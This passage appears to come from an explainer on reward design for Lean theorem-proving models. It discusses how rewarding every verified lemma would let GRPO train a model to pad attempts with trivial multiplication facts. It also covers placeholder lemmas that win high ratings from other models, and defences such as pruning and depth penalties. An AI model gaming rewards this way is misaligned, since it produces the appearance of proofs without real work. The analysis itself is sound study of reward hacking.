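| AlphaProof Nexus | sketches, apart from their placeholders | high ratings from other models, which guide the search | unproved lemmas and informal plans |
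| Kim and Yun | each tactic, after the attempt | accepted proofs, with a lighter penalty for valid tactics in rejected ones | whether a valid tactic helps |

### Paying for every verified lemma

A developer could go further and give a positive reward for each lemma that Lean verifies, even if the lemma doesn't contribute to a successful proof. The true lemma about 8 would then earn a reward even if the proof attempt later failed, while the false lemma about 16 never could.

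Rewarding every verified lemma would give 30 = 2 · 3 · 5 the same reward as the lemma about 8. Suppose a finished proof gets a reward of 1 and each verified lemma adds 0.1. A finished proof with one lemma would get 1.1, while an attempt that proves only twelve multiplication facts would get 1.2. The second is far easier, so GRPO would train the model to write multiplication facts.

None of these provers gives a positive reward for lemmas in that way, so the evidence is indirect. In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues on school problems, the small model rewarded only for matching steps wrote long, repetitive solutions. The placeholder lemmas in AlphaProof Nexus are a related warning, although the ratings only steered a search and did not train the model. Kim and Yun's scheme further reinforces every tactic in an accepted proof, including idle ones, which might have encouraged padding,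 but they report that average proof length stayed stable, so it apparently didn't.

Their design probably discourages padding, because valid tactics in a rejected proof never earn a positive score, so adding more of them gains nothing. AlphaProof's penalty for depth also discourages padding, as does NanoProof's program, which removes unnecessary tactics from a proof before it becomes a training example.

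A more precise rule, based on pruning, would reward only the lemmas that a finished proof needs. Lean could apply it by removing each lemma and checking the rest of the proof again. The multiplication facts would then get no reward. But neither would the true lemma in a failed attempt, because a true lemma would again count only if a finished proof used it. Lean's kernel can't judge which unused lemmas are worth having, so someone would have to.

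The subgoal training in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 avoids part of the difficulty by having one model choose the lemmas and another learn from proving them, so the learner can't choose easy ones. The learner can be rewarded for proving a true lemma that never became part of a finished proof, as long as DeepSeek-V3 proposed it. The judgment that the lemma is worth stating then comes from DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning, which Lean doesn't check.
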